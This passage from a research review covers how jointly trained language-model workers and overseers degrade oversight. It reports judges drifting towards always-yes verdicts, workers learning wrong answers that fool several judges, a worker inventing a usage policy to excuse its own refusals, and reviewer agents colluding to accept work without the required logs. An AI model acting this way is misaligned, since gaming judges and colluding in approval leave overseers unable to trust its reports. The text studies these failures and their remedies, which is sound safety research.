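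Joint training raised the German score by about 8 points and cut the English score by more than half. In one run, the first program wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 sentences where a human translator had written "child". The second program had learned to translate "punk" as the German word for "child", although no training text linked the two words. Training for task success alone can produce messages that an outside reader cannot interpret.

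As in Hanabi, the drift was unnecessary. Training only the second program, which left the English unchanged, produced about three-quarters of the gain in German. The pairs that also had to write good English did best. But a reward for fluency is a weak safeguard by itself because a fluent sentence can have the wrong meaning, so Lee and colleagues added the picture reward.

Later researchers found other ways to limit drift. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, repeatedly copied the speaking program, trained the copy on the task for a while, and then trained the original to imitate the copy's messages. This reduced drift and improved the task score. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, studied one program that writes instructions and another that carries them out. They proved that training on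 many tasks at once eliminates drift in a well-known family of signalling games, and found that it reduced drift in a complex strategy game. One plausible reason is that a word that has to work in many tasks can't take on a meaning that suits only one.

Drift and private codes seem to come more from training than from conversation. In a reference game, one player describes an object so that another can pick it out, and people who play several rounds soon settle on short names. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) found that no off-the-shelf language model it tested did this. After further training on this skill, the models' messages became shorter and more stable. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), pairs of GPT-5 agents played such games successfully but formed no conventions specific to their partner. Two language models that have never trained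 together are therefore less likely to share a private code than Hu's Hanabi players.

### Language-model teams and the member that stops contributing

A shared reward can also train one member of a team to contribute little. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied teams in which one agent planned the solution to a mathematics problem and another carried out the steps. Both agents used the same weights and were rewarded only for a correct final answer. As training went on, the second agent increasingly summarised or copied the planner's output, or returned a blank.

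The researchers measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's access to one step of the dialogue and recording how much its predictions for the next step changed. Under standard training, the second agent's influence rose slightly at first and then fell towards zero. On 500 mathematics problems, the agents together scored 75.0% before training and 74.4% after. Instructions against trivial answers raised the score only to 75.6%.

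Zhang and colleagues trace the problem partly to the training formula, which divides each dialogue's update by its number of turns. If a two-turn dialogue and a six-turn dialogue both reach the right answer, each turn gets half of the update in the first but only a sixth in the second. Training therefore favours whatever keeps dialogues short, including an agent that adds nothing. They removed the division, rewarded steps that influenced later ones, and taught the second agent to discard its earlier work and start again when that helped. Average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks were as follows.

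| Model size | Single agent | Team, standard training | Team, revised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55.1 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion weights | 58.1 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

This team wasn't colluding, because nobody gained, and the same was true of the team in Feng's experiment that stopped searching. Measuring a reviewer's influence in the same way would show whether the reviewer had stopped contributing, but it wouldn't show why.

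A common reward also doesn't show a designer who did the work, as He, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*. For teams that report a list of findings, they instead base each member's credit on how much its claims add to the team's score, averaged over the possible combinations of members. As with an overseer's approvals, the designer must still penalize mistakes, or members learn to report everything. If the penalty for a false claim is c times the reward for a true one, adding a claim raises the expected reward only when its chance of being true is above c/(1 + c).

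The 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists free-riding under a shared reward as a recurring failure in this field. It adds that when a verifier comes from the same model family as the worker, the two can drift together until the verifier's reward carries no information. This resembles collusion by an overseer, but shared errors could cause it as easily as an incentive to approve the worker's output.

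Agents trained on a collective reward don't always free-ride. In the organisations that Zarov and colleagues trained this way, average scores on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, and the share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. One likely reason is that each task had a time limit, which made it worthwhile to divide the work. The formula in Zhang's experiment instead favoured short dialogues.

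Even so, the agents didn't become more cooperative in general. Zarov and colleagues tested them on a stag hunt, a game in which at least six of eight players must choose the risky option for it to pay off, while the safe option always pays 4. The share choosing the risky option fell from 98% to 56% over training. The agents' written reasoning referred more often to the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but it didn't become more selfish. They seem to have learned how to work in the organisations they trained in rather than to trust other agents more broadly.

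They also did not become consistently more or less loyal to outsiders. In a test where other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack, they always refused, but the share of runs in which any of them alerted the evaluation team fell from 77% early in training to zero by the end. In another test about a doctored safety report, the share of engineers who told the regulator fell from 68% to about 37%, recovered to 68%, and ended at 53%.

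Those tests took place outside the training tasks. No agent had a duty to report on a teammate in those tasks or in the other experiments. A shared reward reliably produces partner-specific conventions when many codes would work equally well and nothing in training discourages private ones. But a Hanabi player has no reason to report on its partner, and the designer wants the same high score as both players. The person trying to read the translators' English is the closest these experiments come to an outsider whom a private convention could harm. An overseer is supposed to give the designer a true verdict, which may lower its own reward and the worker's. Testing whether training teaches it to stop giving true verdicts requires experiments in which one model judges another's work.

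## Experiments that train one model to do the work and to judge it

Models that grade their own answers and then train on those grades provide the most direct evidence on whether joint training makes an overseer's judgments less reliable.

### A model that marks its own answers

Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a small language model, in this way. Each task was an instruction with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". Before training, a different model turned every instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Command R7B wrote several answers to each instruction, then reread each answer against one checklist question at a time and voted yes or no. An answer that passed every item earned the full reward, and other answers earned partial credit.

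A simple program can check requirements like these, so the researchers had a ground truth, which they kept out of the self-marking runs. The model initially scored 73.9% on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 such instructions. After 400 steps of training on its own verdicts, it scored 55.1%, even though the reward it gave itself had risen.

The other runs make it less likely that inaccurate marking alone explains this, although training on inaccurate marks could make a model worse.

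| Judge during training | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 73.9% |
| Same model, still training, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Same model, frozen | 200 | 73.8% |
| Same model, still training, all safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| Separate model with 20 billion weights | 500 | 84.2% |
| Separate model with 120 billion weights | 500 | 85.0% |
| Rule-checking program | 500 | 88.9% |

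With a frozen copy of the starting model as judge, the worker's performance neither improved nor dropped. It dropped when the judge's weights changed along with the worker's. The comparison isn't exact, because one run was twice as long as the other. Dash and colleagues say only that the drop is "consistent with" a judge that approves nearly every answer. Comparing the judge's verdicts on a fixed set of wrong answers before and after training would provide stronger evidence.

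The simplest of several safeguards in the run that reached 77.0% was repeated voting. The model judges each checklist item three or eight times, and the item passes if at least 75% of the votes are yes, which means all three or at least six of the eight. This helps with items the model is unsure about. If it would vote yes half the time, then with eight votes the item passes only about 14% of the time. But voting doesn't correct a bias. If the model votes yes 95% of the time on a requirement the answer fails to meet, then with eight votes the item passes about 99% of the time.

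The gold examples, whose labels are known in advance, deal with bias more directly. Dash and colleagues combined them with their penalty on yes-votes for answers that fail the overall check. If an answer has the required three bullet points but uses the forbidden word "travel", the penalty discourages the correct yes about the bullet points as well as any mistaken yes about the word. That may be why a lighter penalty worked better. With gold examples and three votes per item, the model scored 74.8% at a penalty weight of 0.5 and 75.6% at 0.1. The penalty also has no effect once the judge has collapsed into passing every item, because no answer then fails the overall check.

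The remaining safeguard is replay, which uses the model's own lopsided votes as labels. An item counts as a yes if at least 75% of the votes were yes and as a no if at most 37.5% were. Adding replay raised the score to 76.3%, and increasing the number of votes from three to eight raised it to 77.0%.

So a model that judges itself can improve a little. But the safeguarded runs lasted only 100 steps, a quarter as long as the run that collapsed, so they don't show whether the safeguards would have prevented a collapse in a longer run. Several of the changes from one version to the next were also smaller than one point, which could easily be chance on 541 instructions. The separate judges did much better, and had already brought the worker to 82.4% and 84.0% by step 200. Both were far larger than Command R7B, though, so some of that advantage must come from their size rather than their independence.

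### The same judge, frozen and unfrozen

In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) ran a better-matched comparison using a model that can both draw a picture from a written prompt and answer questions about pictures. The model's reward for a picture was how strongly it leaned towards "yes" when asked whether the picture matched the prompt. The judge used the weights being trained in one version and the original weights in the other, with everything else the same. As a check, they used two benchmarks and a panel of three outside models that predict which pictures people prefer.

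In both versions, the model's own reward rose while the panel's scores fell. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether pictures contain what the prompt asked for, the score fell by 7.6 points with the frozen judge and 9.4 with the changing one. About four-fifths of the loss therefore occurred even when the judge never changed, which is one-sided gaming. The pictures still looked coherent and varied but no longer matched their prompts. For instance, a white truck became a van.

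The gap between the model's own reward and the panel's scores grew wider in all five runs with a changing judge than in any of the five runs with a frozen judge. To measure how training affected the judge, Chen and Pan set aside pairs of good and bad pictures before training and had the judge score them again at each stage. The original judge scored the good picture higher 81% of the time. By the end, the changing judge did so only 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

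This is the clearest evidence that training a worker can damage an overseer that shares its weights. It doesn't show that the judge became more lenient, because a judge that raised all its scores by the same amount would still rank every pair correctly. Chen and Pan left out the term in the training update that targets the scores themselves, so the judge changed only as a side effect of the updates that trained the model to draw, not directly because of a reward for approval. Designers who share weights between the two roles should probably expect some of this damage whatever they reward.

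Freezing the judge after the first 250 steps removed 89% of the extra harm from shared weights, but the one-sided gaming continued, and GenEval fell from 49.5 before training to 44.9. When the outside panel also scored one picture in sixteen and its scores replaced the model's own for those pictures, GenEval rose to 54.4. With further refinements, including a rule for choosing which pictures to send to the panel, it reached 60.2, compared with 56.0 when a separate frozen judge scored every picture.

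### When tests set the reward

Singh and colleagues, who warned that a generator and verifier can collude, didn't reward either role for the verifier's approval. The generator received a reward of 1 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. The verifier read two programs at a time and gave each a score, later rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The verifier's reward was higher the closer its scores were to 1 for correct programs and 0 for wrong ones. Two things went wrong even with these rewards.

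In one failure, the verifier gave every program a safe score of about 0.5. Under the plain version of this reward, a score of v earns v if the program is right and 1 − v if it is wrong, so 0.5 always earns 0.5. A verifier that knows a program has a 60% chance of being right can do better by giving it a score of 1, which earns 0.6 on average. But if half the programs are right and the verifier can't yet tell which, every score earns 0.5 on average, so the reward doesn't push it away from 0.5. Singh and colleagues therefore rewarded only scores within 0.2 of the correct score, 1 or 0. A score of 0.5 then earns nothing, while 0.9 earns 0.9 for a right program and nothing for a wrong one.

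"Collusion" seems the wrong word for this failure, since the verifier could fail this way with any generator. The failure does affect the worker, however. In a version where the verifier scored one program at a time, leaving out the 0.2 rule made the model's own programming collapse.

The other failure, the drift into empty programs, is closer to collusion. If the two roles were separate models, the generator's training would not favour empty programs, since they earn it nothing. But a single model trains on the sum of the two rewards. When all its attempts at a hard problem fail, they all earn 0, so the generator's reward does not change the shared weights. Only the judging reward does, and the programs can drift towards whatever is easiest to judge. Requiring at least one correct program in every pair removes the reward for judging pairs in which both programs obviously fail.

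### Wrong answers that convince other judges

A judge that has hardly changed can seem more lenient because its pass rate rises. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had small Qwen3 models answer school mathematics problems and judge their own answers. In each round, the model gave four answers to each question, then accepted or rejected each one without seeing the correct answer. Training made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Zhou used the correct answers only to audit the result.

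During training, the judge's pass rate on the test questions rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. This looks like the same always-yes collapse that Dash and colleagues describe.

Zhou then had the original judge, with its weights frozen, mark the worker's wrong answers from before and after training. On a set of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. The worker had learned to write more convincing wrong answers, which is enough to account for the whole rise in the pass rate without any change in the judge. About 70% of the later answers in this set were wrong, and accepting 89% of those, plus nearly all the right answers, gives a pass rate of about 91%, the same as Zhou recorded after training.

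Two further experiments support this. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the gap between the judge's pass rate and actual accuracy didn't grow, and accuracy rose by three percentage points. The other experiment, on programming problems, shows that searching for what a fixed judge rates highly is enough to produce a large gap. Zhou trained nothing and picked the program the judge rated highest. With one program to choose from, the judge overestimated the share of working programs by 20 percentage points. With sixteen, it overestimated by 59, although the chosen programs worked only slightly more often than with one.

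The wrong answers from the mathematics experiment also fooled judges that had played no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the worker's own model | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all three agreeing | 44% | 55% |

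This transfer looks more like shared error, with several judges accepting the same kind of plausible mistake, than a private understanding between one worker and one judge, which shouldn't transfer this way. After training, all three judges on the panel accepted the same 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 if their mistakes had been unrelated. Llama is a partial exception because it had plenty of room to become more lenient but moved by only 9 points, so some of what the worker learned was probably specific to its own judge.

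Using the panel of three judges as the training reward didn't help. The worker learned to satisfy all three at once, and the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The false approval rate of a larger judge outside the panel also rose, from 56% to 85%.

There are limits to how far these figures generalise. Zhou made the worker answer without reasoning first, precisely in order to keep its accuracy low. The gap between the pass rate and the truth is

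gap = (1 − accuracy) × false approval rate − accuracy × false rejection rate,

so it can never be larger than the share of wrong answers. At 20% accuracy that leaves room for a gap of 80 points. When the worker could reason, it got about 84% of answers right in one test, and the gap was only 9 points. Training doesn't always open a gap, either. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as both worker and judge, the pass rate rose in three of five runs and stayed roughly flat in the other two.

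Other researchers have found that a worker can learn to game a judge that stays fixed. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained a small Llama model against a judge with 4 billion weights. The worker learned to refuse a request, make up a usage policy that forbade it, and then declare its own refusal appropriate. The same trick worked on far larger judges. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the small model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a judge several times the worker's size accepted a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. That worker's accuracy stayed flat under the judge's reward but rose by about five percentage points when known answers set the reward instead.

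### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's judge could have caught most of these mistakes, since it got 93% of the problems right when it solved them itself. Yet when Zhou told it to recompute the answer before giving a verdict, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. The false approval rate fell to 1.2% when Zhou told it to write down its own answer before making any comparison, and to accept the worker's answer only if the two matched. The judge could still see the worker's answer the whole time.

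A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false approval rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was 7% here. The actual false approval rate was 72%, so the answer the judge was shown must have influenced its supposed recomputation. The weakness these judges share is therefore more in how they judge than in what they know.

This also works during training. Zhou rewarded the worker only when its answer matched one that the judge had reached without seeing the worker's. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the method stopped the gaming but did not noticeably improve the worker's mathematics.

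Having the judge answer first works only if the judge can do the task. On the programming problems, answering first reduced the overestimate from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion weights, but increased it from 59 to 64 for one with 1.7 billion, whose own programs were mostly wrong. The method also requires answers that can be compared, which rules out most essays and many designs. Some of the benefit may come from giving the judge more room to think. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems itself could write up to 2,048 tokens (pieces of words), while the one that only gave a score had 256.

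### Joint training that improves the overseer

Freezing the overseer causes a different problem, because its judgments get worse as the worker's output moves away from anything the overseer was good at judging. In Chen and Pan's experiment, the correlation between the frozen judge's ranking of pictures and the outside panel's fell from 0.76 at the start to 0.18 once the generator had changed a lot.

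Singh and colleagues found that a verifier does better if it trains alongside the generator. They compared their jointly trained model with one that practised judging only on programs the original model had written before training. Each model then wrote several programs per problem and chose the best by its own judgment. The jointly trained model chose a working program more often on all three benchmarks. Its first attempts were also better than those of a model trained only to write programs, by 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points, even though it had half as much practice at writing because half of its training attempts went to judging.

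Training a model only to judge answers may be enough to make it better at producing them. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only for checking its own answers became about as good at producing them as a model trained in the usual way.

Singh and colleagues used tests to check which programs worked. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, got a similar benefit without known answers. Their model attempts each mathematics problem 64 times, and they measure confidence by the share of attempts that give the most common answer.

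- If at least 60% agree, the model treats the most common answer as correct and uses it to train the verifier.
- If fewer than 40% agree, the verifier checks the leading candidates. The model trains on the most common of those it approves, or skips the problem if it approves none.
- In between, the model trains on the most common answer and leaves the verifier out of it.

When Li and colleagues froze the verifier, its error rate climbed above 35% as the worker improved, but the error rate fell when they kept training it. The worker also solved more problems from a 2025 mathematics competition when the verifier kept training, 18.2% compared with 9.8% when it stayed frozen.

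The model was again training on its own opinions, but the verifier avoided always-yes collapse because it was rewarded for agreeing with the chosen answer rather than for saying yes. On problems with high agreement, it judged up to three different answers, only one of which could be the chosen answer. A verifier that approved all three would be wrong twice, and Li and colleagues penalized wrong approvals more heavily than wrong rejections. Even so, the verifier's false-positive ratio fell only to about 0.6, so wrong approvals remained common.

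Filtering the judge's training labels also matters. Chen and Pan periodically updated their otherwise frozen judge on its own labels for the generator's latest pictures. Each update helped for a while, but the best correlation with the outside panel fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the fifth. Li and colleagues also used the model's own labels, but took the verifier's easier training examples only from problems on which most of 64 attempts agreed. Hwang and Hwang's analysis shows that a popular wrong answer can take over, but agreement seems to be a good enough filter for mathematics problems that the model can already mostly solve.

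Designers have also tried sharing weights between the two roles without rewarding the overseer for approval. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) describes one model that writes research reports and chooses the criteria for judging them. As evaluator, the model is rewarded according to how far the conclusions of different reports agree, so it gains nothing directly from giving high marks, although reports can agree and still be wrong. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), one model writes both the answers and the marking criteria, but a small frozen model does all the scoring. The model being trained therefore can't score its own answers leniently, though without other safeguards it could still write lenient criteria.

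### Swapping old and new partners

A designer who saves a copy of each model before joint training can later investigate a rise in the false approval rate. The designer pairs the old and new versions of the worker and overseer in all four combinations and measures how much wrong work the overseer approves in each. Comparing the results shows how much of the rise comes from changes in the worker, changes in the overseer and the interaction between them. The figures below are invented.

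| | Old overseer | New overseer |
|---|---|---|
| **Old worker's wrong answers** | 20% approved | 30% approved |
| **New worker's wrong answers** | 35% approved | 75% approved |

The old overseer approves 15 percentage points more of the new worker's wrong answers than of the old worker's. Its weights are the same in both cases, so this increase is one-sided gaming. The new overseer approves 10 points more of the old worker's wrong answers than the old overseer did, so it has become slightly more lenient in general. If these two changes added up, the new pair would have a false approval rate of 45%. The actual rate is 75%, so the other 30 points come from the pairing of the new worker with the new overseer.

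If the overseer had instead become lenient with every worker, it might approve 70% of the old worker's wrong answers and 75% of the new worker's. Most of the rise would appear even with the old worker, and the fit between the new models would add nothing. An overseer rewarded for every approval should produce this pattern. A designer who finds no special fit between the two models therefore can't rule out collusion, and should examine just as carefully how the new overseer treats the old worker.

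The published checks fill in parts of this table. Zhou's test with the original judge gives 65% and 89% for the old overseer's column. Chen and Pan's set of saved pictures is similar to the old worker's row, but they measured how well the judge ranked the pictures rather than how many bad ones it approved.

The test works for a single model that plays both roles, because the designer can use one saved copy as the worker and another as the overseer. A better worker gets the easy problems right, so its remaining wrong answers tend to come from harder problems, where any overseer would struggle. The designer should therefore compare answers to problems that both versions of the worker got wrong. The sample also has to be large enough, since the estimate of 30 points has a standard error of about 6 with 200 wrong answers in each of the four cells, and about 13 with 50. The estimate also assumes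 that the two changes add together. If each change instead multiplies the odds of approval, the predicted approval rate for the new pair is 48%, which leaves 27 points for the fit.

A large fit may mean that the two models developed a private convention, or that training led them to a weakness any similar pair would share. Cross-play can distinguish these by pairing the new worker with an overseer from a separate training run. If that overseer approves only about 45% of the worker's wrong answers, the fit is probably private to the original pair. If it also approves 75%, replacing the overseer with another of the same kind won't help.

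These swaps can't show whether the reward caused the problem, because Chen and Pan's judge got worse without being directly rewarded for leniency. To find out, the designer has to train the pair again with the overseer rewarded only for accurate verdicts, then refill the table.

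## Experiments with agents that check each other's work

A reviewer can become lenient even if nobody changes its weights. Many agents keep a record of their earlier work and the feedback on it, and read that record before each new task. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave language models their previous attempts at a task with a score for each, and the answers improved as the record grew. They regard this as reinforcement learning in the model's memory. In the same way, two agents that review each other can learn to stop checking.

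### A log that doesn't fit

The main evidence comes from a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang designed. *PROVE* and Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* (2026) both build on it. Two agents, Alice and Bob, play a series of episodes. In each episode, each agent does its own task, such as checking whether a short program meets its specification, and the game logs every tool the agent uses. The agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work.

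Under the rule, an agent may accept only after receiving its partner's complete, unaltered log. In *PROVE*, a log is typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but an agent can send only about 1,000 characters in total per episode. The complete log therefore never arrives, so under the rule the agent can only reject.

An agent can still send useful evidence. In one of Cahyono's episodes, Bob examined a function that checks whether a password is strong. The specification allows eight-character passwords, but the code required more than eight characters. Bob sent Alice a password that exposed the fault and explained that the log was too long to send. The report is fairly convincing, though it isn't what the rule requires.

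After the verdicts, the game reveals which ones were correct, and both agents receive 10 points for every correct verdict. Each agent then writes a private note, which stays in its memory along with everything else.

Suppose the partner's work is right with probability p. Without the log, accepting earns 10p on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so accepting earns more whenever p is above 1/2. The untrained model in *PROVE*, Qwen3.6-27B, solves about 87% of its tasks, so blindly accepting its work earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earns 1.3. If both agents accept, each collects 17.4 points per episode, compared with 2.6 if both reject.

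The points reward accuracy rather than approval, but they don't depend on whether an agent obeys the rule about the log. An agent that obeys it gives the wrong verdict 87% of the time.

An obvious remedy is an extra penalty for accepting wrong work. *PROVE* calculates how large it would have to be. Let a correct verdict earn 1 and an incorrect one −1, and subtract a further λ when the agent accepts work that is wrong. The average rewards are then

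accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − p) − p,

and rejecting is better only if

λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p).

The penalty has to exceed 1 if p is 0.6, about 11 if p is 0.87, 36 if p is 0.95, and 196 if p is 0.99. The required penalty grows without limit as workers improve, because wrong work becomes rarer and each mistaken approval has to outweigh more correct ones. A penalty that is large enough for one version of a worker may therefore be too small for the next.

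### From rejection to approval

In the first episode, the untrained agents in *PROVE* never accepted work without the raw log. One of them rejected its partner's work for this reason, then learned that the work was correct. It rejected work without a log again, with the same result. By the fourth episode it had written in its notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and it accepted its partner's work. The feedback confirmed this verdict. Its partner had changed in the same way, and from then on they accepted each other's work without the log.

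This path was typical. Feedback contradicted 91% of the untrained agents' rejections. After 78% of those contradictions, the agent wrote a note that loosened the rule. It accepted in the next episode after 72% of those notes, but after only 9% of other notes. An agent that had accepted and earned the points accepted again 98% of the time. By the sixth episode, every agent had accepted at least once.

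The notes predict the change well, but they may not cause it. An agent might write such a note because the feedback has already made it likely to accept.

Of the 45 colluding pairs that Cahyono studied, nine reached an explicit agreement in their messages around the time they first both accepted. The other 36 began colluding tacitly.

*PROVE* (Shi, Zhang and Yang) reports at least one episode of mutual blind acceptance in 93.6% of runs across ten models. On its ten test task sequences, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemma solved 86% of its tasks, so it had nearly the same incentive to accept as Qwen did. This suggests that some models mostly follow a rule that lowers their score, even though the reward favors collusion.

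### Is blind approval sensible?

These agents arguably did nothing wrong, since the rule was impossible to satisfy, the partner was usually right, and a summary like Bob's contains real evidence. A sensible employee might also accept such work rather than reject everything. Cahyono partly agrees, and calls accepting a summary "a reasonable adaptation" to a rule that nobody can follow.

If the agents used the summaries to judge the work, they should have accepted correct work more often than incorrect work. The percentages in *PROVE* imply the following counts for the untrained agents' 200 verdicts in games where the log didn't fit.

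| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right work | 124 | 50 |
| Wrong work | 21 | 5 |

The agents accepted 71% of the correct work and 81% of the incorrect work. That difference is probably due to chance, since only 26 pieces were incorrect, but there is no sign that the agents could tell good work from bad. About 14% of the work they accepted was incorrect, compared with 13% of all the work, so accepting everything without review would have worked about as well.

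The objection is therefore right that accepting is a reasonable guess when the partner is usually correct, but a designer would still be mistaken to take "accepted" to mean "checked". The rejections in the table came mostly from early episodes, when the agents still followed the rule. After the sixth episode, both agents accepted 97.5% of the time.

It is less clear that the two agents were covering for each other, because accepting raises an agent's points whatever its partner does. Cahyono also ran small tests of loyalty with one of the models, GPT-6-Luna. In one, an auditor asked each agent after the verdicts whether the full log had arrived, and an honest "no" took 10 points from the partner. The colluding agents had accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work without the log, yet all 60 of their answers were honest. In another, Bob admitted that some of his tests had failed and asked Alice to accept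 his work as a favour. Alice accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases. These agents seem to have relaxed one rule without becoming generally willing to protect a partner.

### Training agents to insist on the evidence

*PROVE* leaves the game's points and feedback as they are, but trains the agents with a different reward.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Full log arrived, work is right | +1 | −1 |
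| Full log arrived, work is wrong | −1 | +1 |
| Full log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting always beats accepting, however good the partner is, so the designer doesn't have to estimate p or choose a penalty. Rejecting everything isn't the best strategy either, because a correct verdict based on the log earns more. A simple program decides whether the log arrived by cutting it into 50-character pieces and checking that at least 99% of them appear word for word in the partner's messages.

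The training uses GRPO and gives each action credit for the result it most directly affects. For instance, a private note receives the reward of the agent's next verdict, so a note that leads to blind acceptance becomes less likely. Because the same weights are used both to do the work and to review it, the agents also earn a reward for solving their own tasks. Without this reward, task success was 80.8% after four updates, compared with 85.8% before training and 86.7% with the reward.

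The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes each. Some games allowed messages long enough to fit the log. They then tested the model on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each. In games where the log didn't fit, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted fell from 65% to 1%. Task success across all games hardly changed, at 86.5% compared with 87.0%.

The trained agents rejected more often than before, so they received more feedback that contradicted their rejections. They still wrote notes loosening the rule after 32% of contradicted rejections, but only 9% of those notes were followed by an acceptance in the next episode.

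The researchers also paired a trained agent with an untrained one. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, close to its 5.5% with a trained partner. The untrained agent still did so 69% of the time. So the trained agent's strictness doesn't depend on a convention with its training partner, and a designer can improve one reviewer without retraining the others. But a strict partner doesn't seem to make a lenient reviewer stricter.

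Because they were this strict, the trained agents accepted only 11 of 200 pieces of work in the games where the log didn't fit, and one of those 11 was wrong. They let through 20 fewer wrong pieces than the untrained agents, but also 114 fewer right ones. The stricter checking is worthwhile only if a wrong approval does at least 5.7 times as much harm as a right approval does good. That may well be true for a change to a bank's payment system, but it probably isn't for a draft that someone will read anyway.

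The trained agents rejected 70% of wrong work overall, up from 25%, but most of that gain comes from the games in which they rejected nearly everything. When messages were long enough to include the log, they still accepted 15 of 28 wrong pieces, compared with 18 of 26 for the untrained agents. That difference could be due to chance.

The training made agents insist on receiving the evidence, but didn't clearly make them better at finding mistakes in it. The reward may explain why. Once the log has arrived, an agent that accepts everything earns 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74 on average, so it gains little from reading closely.

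The tests also cover only one game and ten task sequences. The trained model stayed strict when the researchers reworded the rule or halved or doubled the message limit, with both agents accepting in at most 1.7% of episodes, but it is unknown whether it would follow a different rule about evidence. The method also needs evidence that a program can check, such as whether a log arrived or whether someone ran the tests. A rule like "accept only if the argument is convincing" would again require a judge.

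### What keeps approval going

Cahyono studied what happens after two agents begin to collude. For each of three models, Cahyono saved 15 pairs at the point where both agents had accepted without the log for the second time. Each saved pair then resumed play several times, with one thing changed each time. Because every version of a pair started from the same history, any consistent difference must come from the change.

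The table gives the share of later episodes, usually the next four or five, in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
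| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stopping the reward made little difference. Two of the models carried on almost unchanged, even with a notice that the points had ended. GPT-6-Luna's rate fell to 56%, but it fell in only 8 of its 15 pairs, so the drop could be due to chance. One DeepSeek agent had apparently come to treat acceptance as the protocol, reasoning, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept."

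The reward seems necessary for collusion to start. Pairs that received no reward or feedback never colluded in 150 episodes for each model.

The penalty subtracted 10 points each time an agent accepted without the log. A correct verdict is worth only 10 points, so rejecting now had a higher expected score for any p below 1, but the agents mostly kept accepting. They had only four episodes to adjust and saw only a lower score, which may not have been enough to identify the cause. An audit message that named the violation worked well for GPT-6-Luna but much less well for the other two.

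When the reward had stopped and one agent was replaced with a fresh copy, the agent that kept its memory still accepted in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. The replacement looks like a complete success in the table because an episode counts only if both agents accept, and the fresh agent never did.

When the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to accept too. Within five episodes, the pair had accepted together at least twice in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, all 15 with DeepSeek and 13 of 15 with Gemini. With two fresh agents, the counts were 2, 15 and 4 out of 15, so one experienced agent made collusion return faster in two of the three models. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model. Pricing algorithms, by contrast, mostly stopped colluding when they met a new rival. These reviewers had learned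 that a summary is good enough, which applies to any partner.

Wiping both agents' memories ended collusion in every pair, but deleting only part of the memory often didn't. The next table shows results from after the reward had stopped without notice.

| Part deleted | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past messages | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Private notes | 66% | 100% | 90% |
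| Reasons given for verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |

The private notes mattered least overall, although they predicted the first acceptance well in *PROVE*. They may help an agent change its mind and then become unnecessary once the record is full of acceptances.

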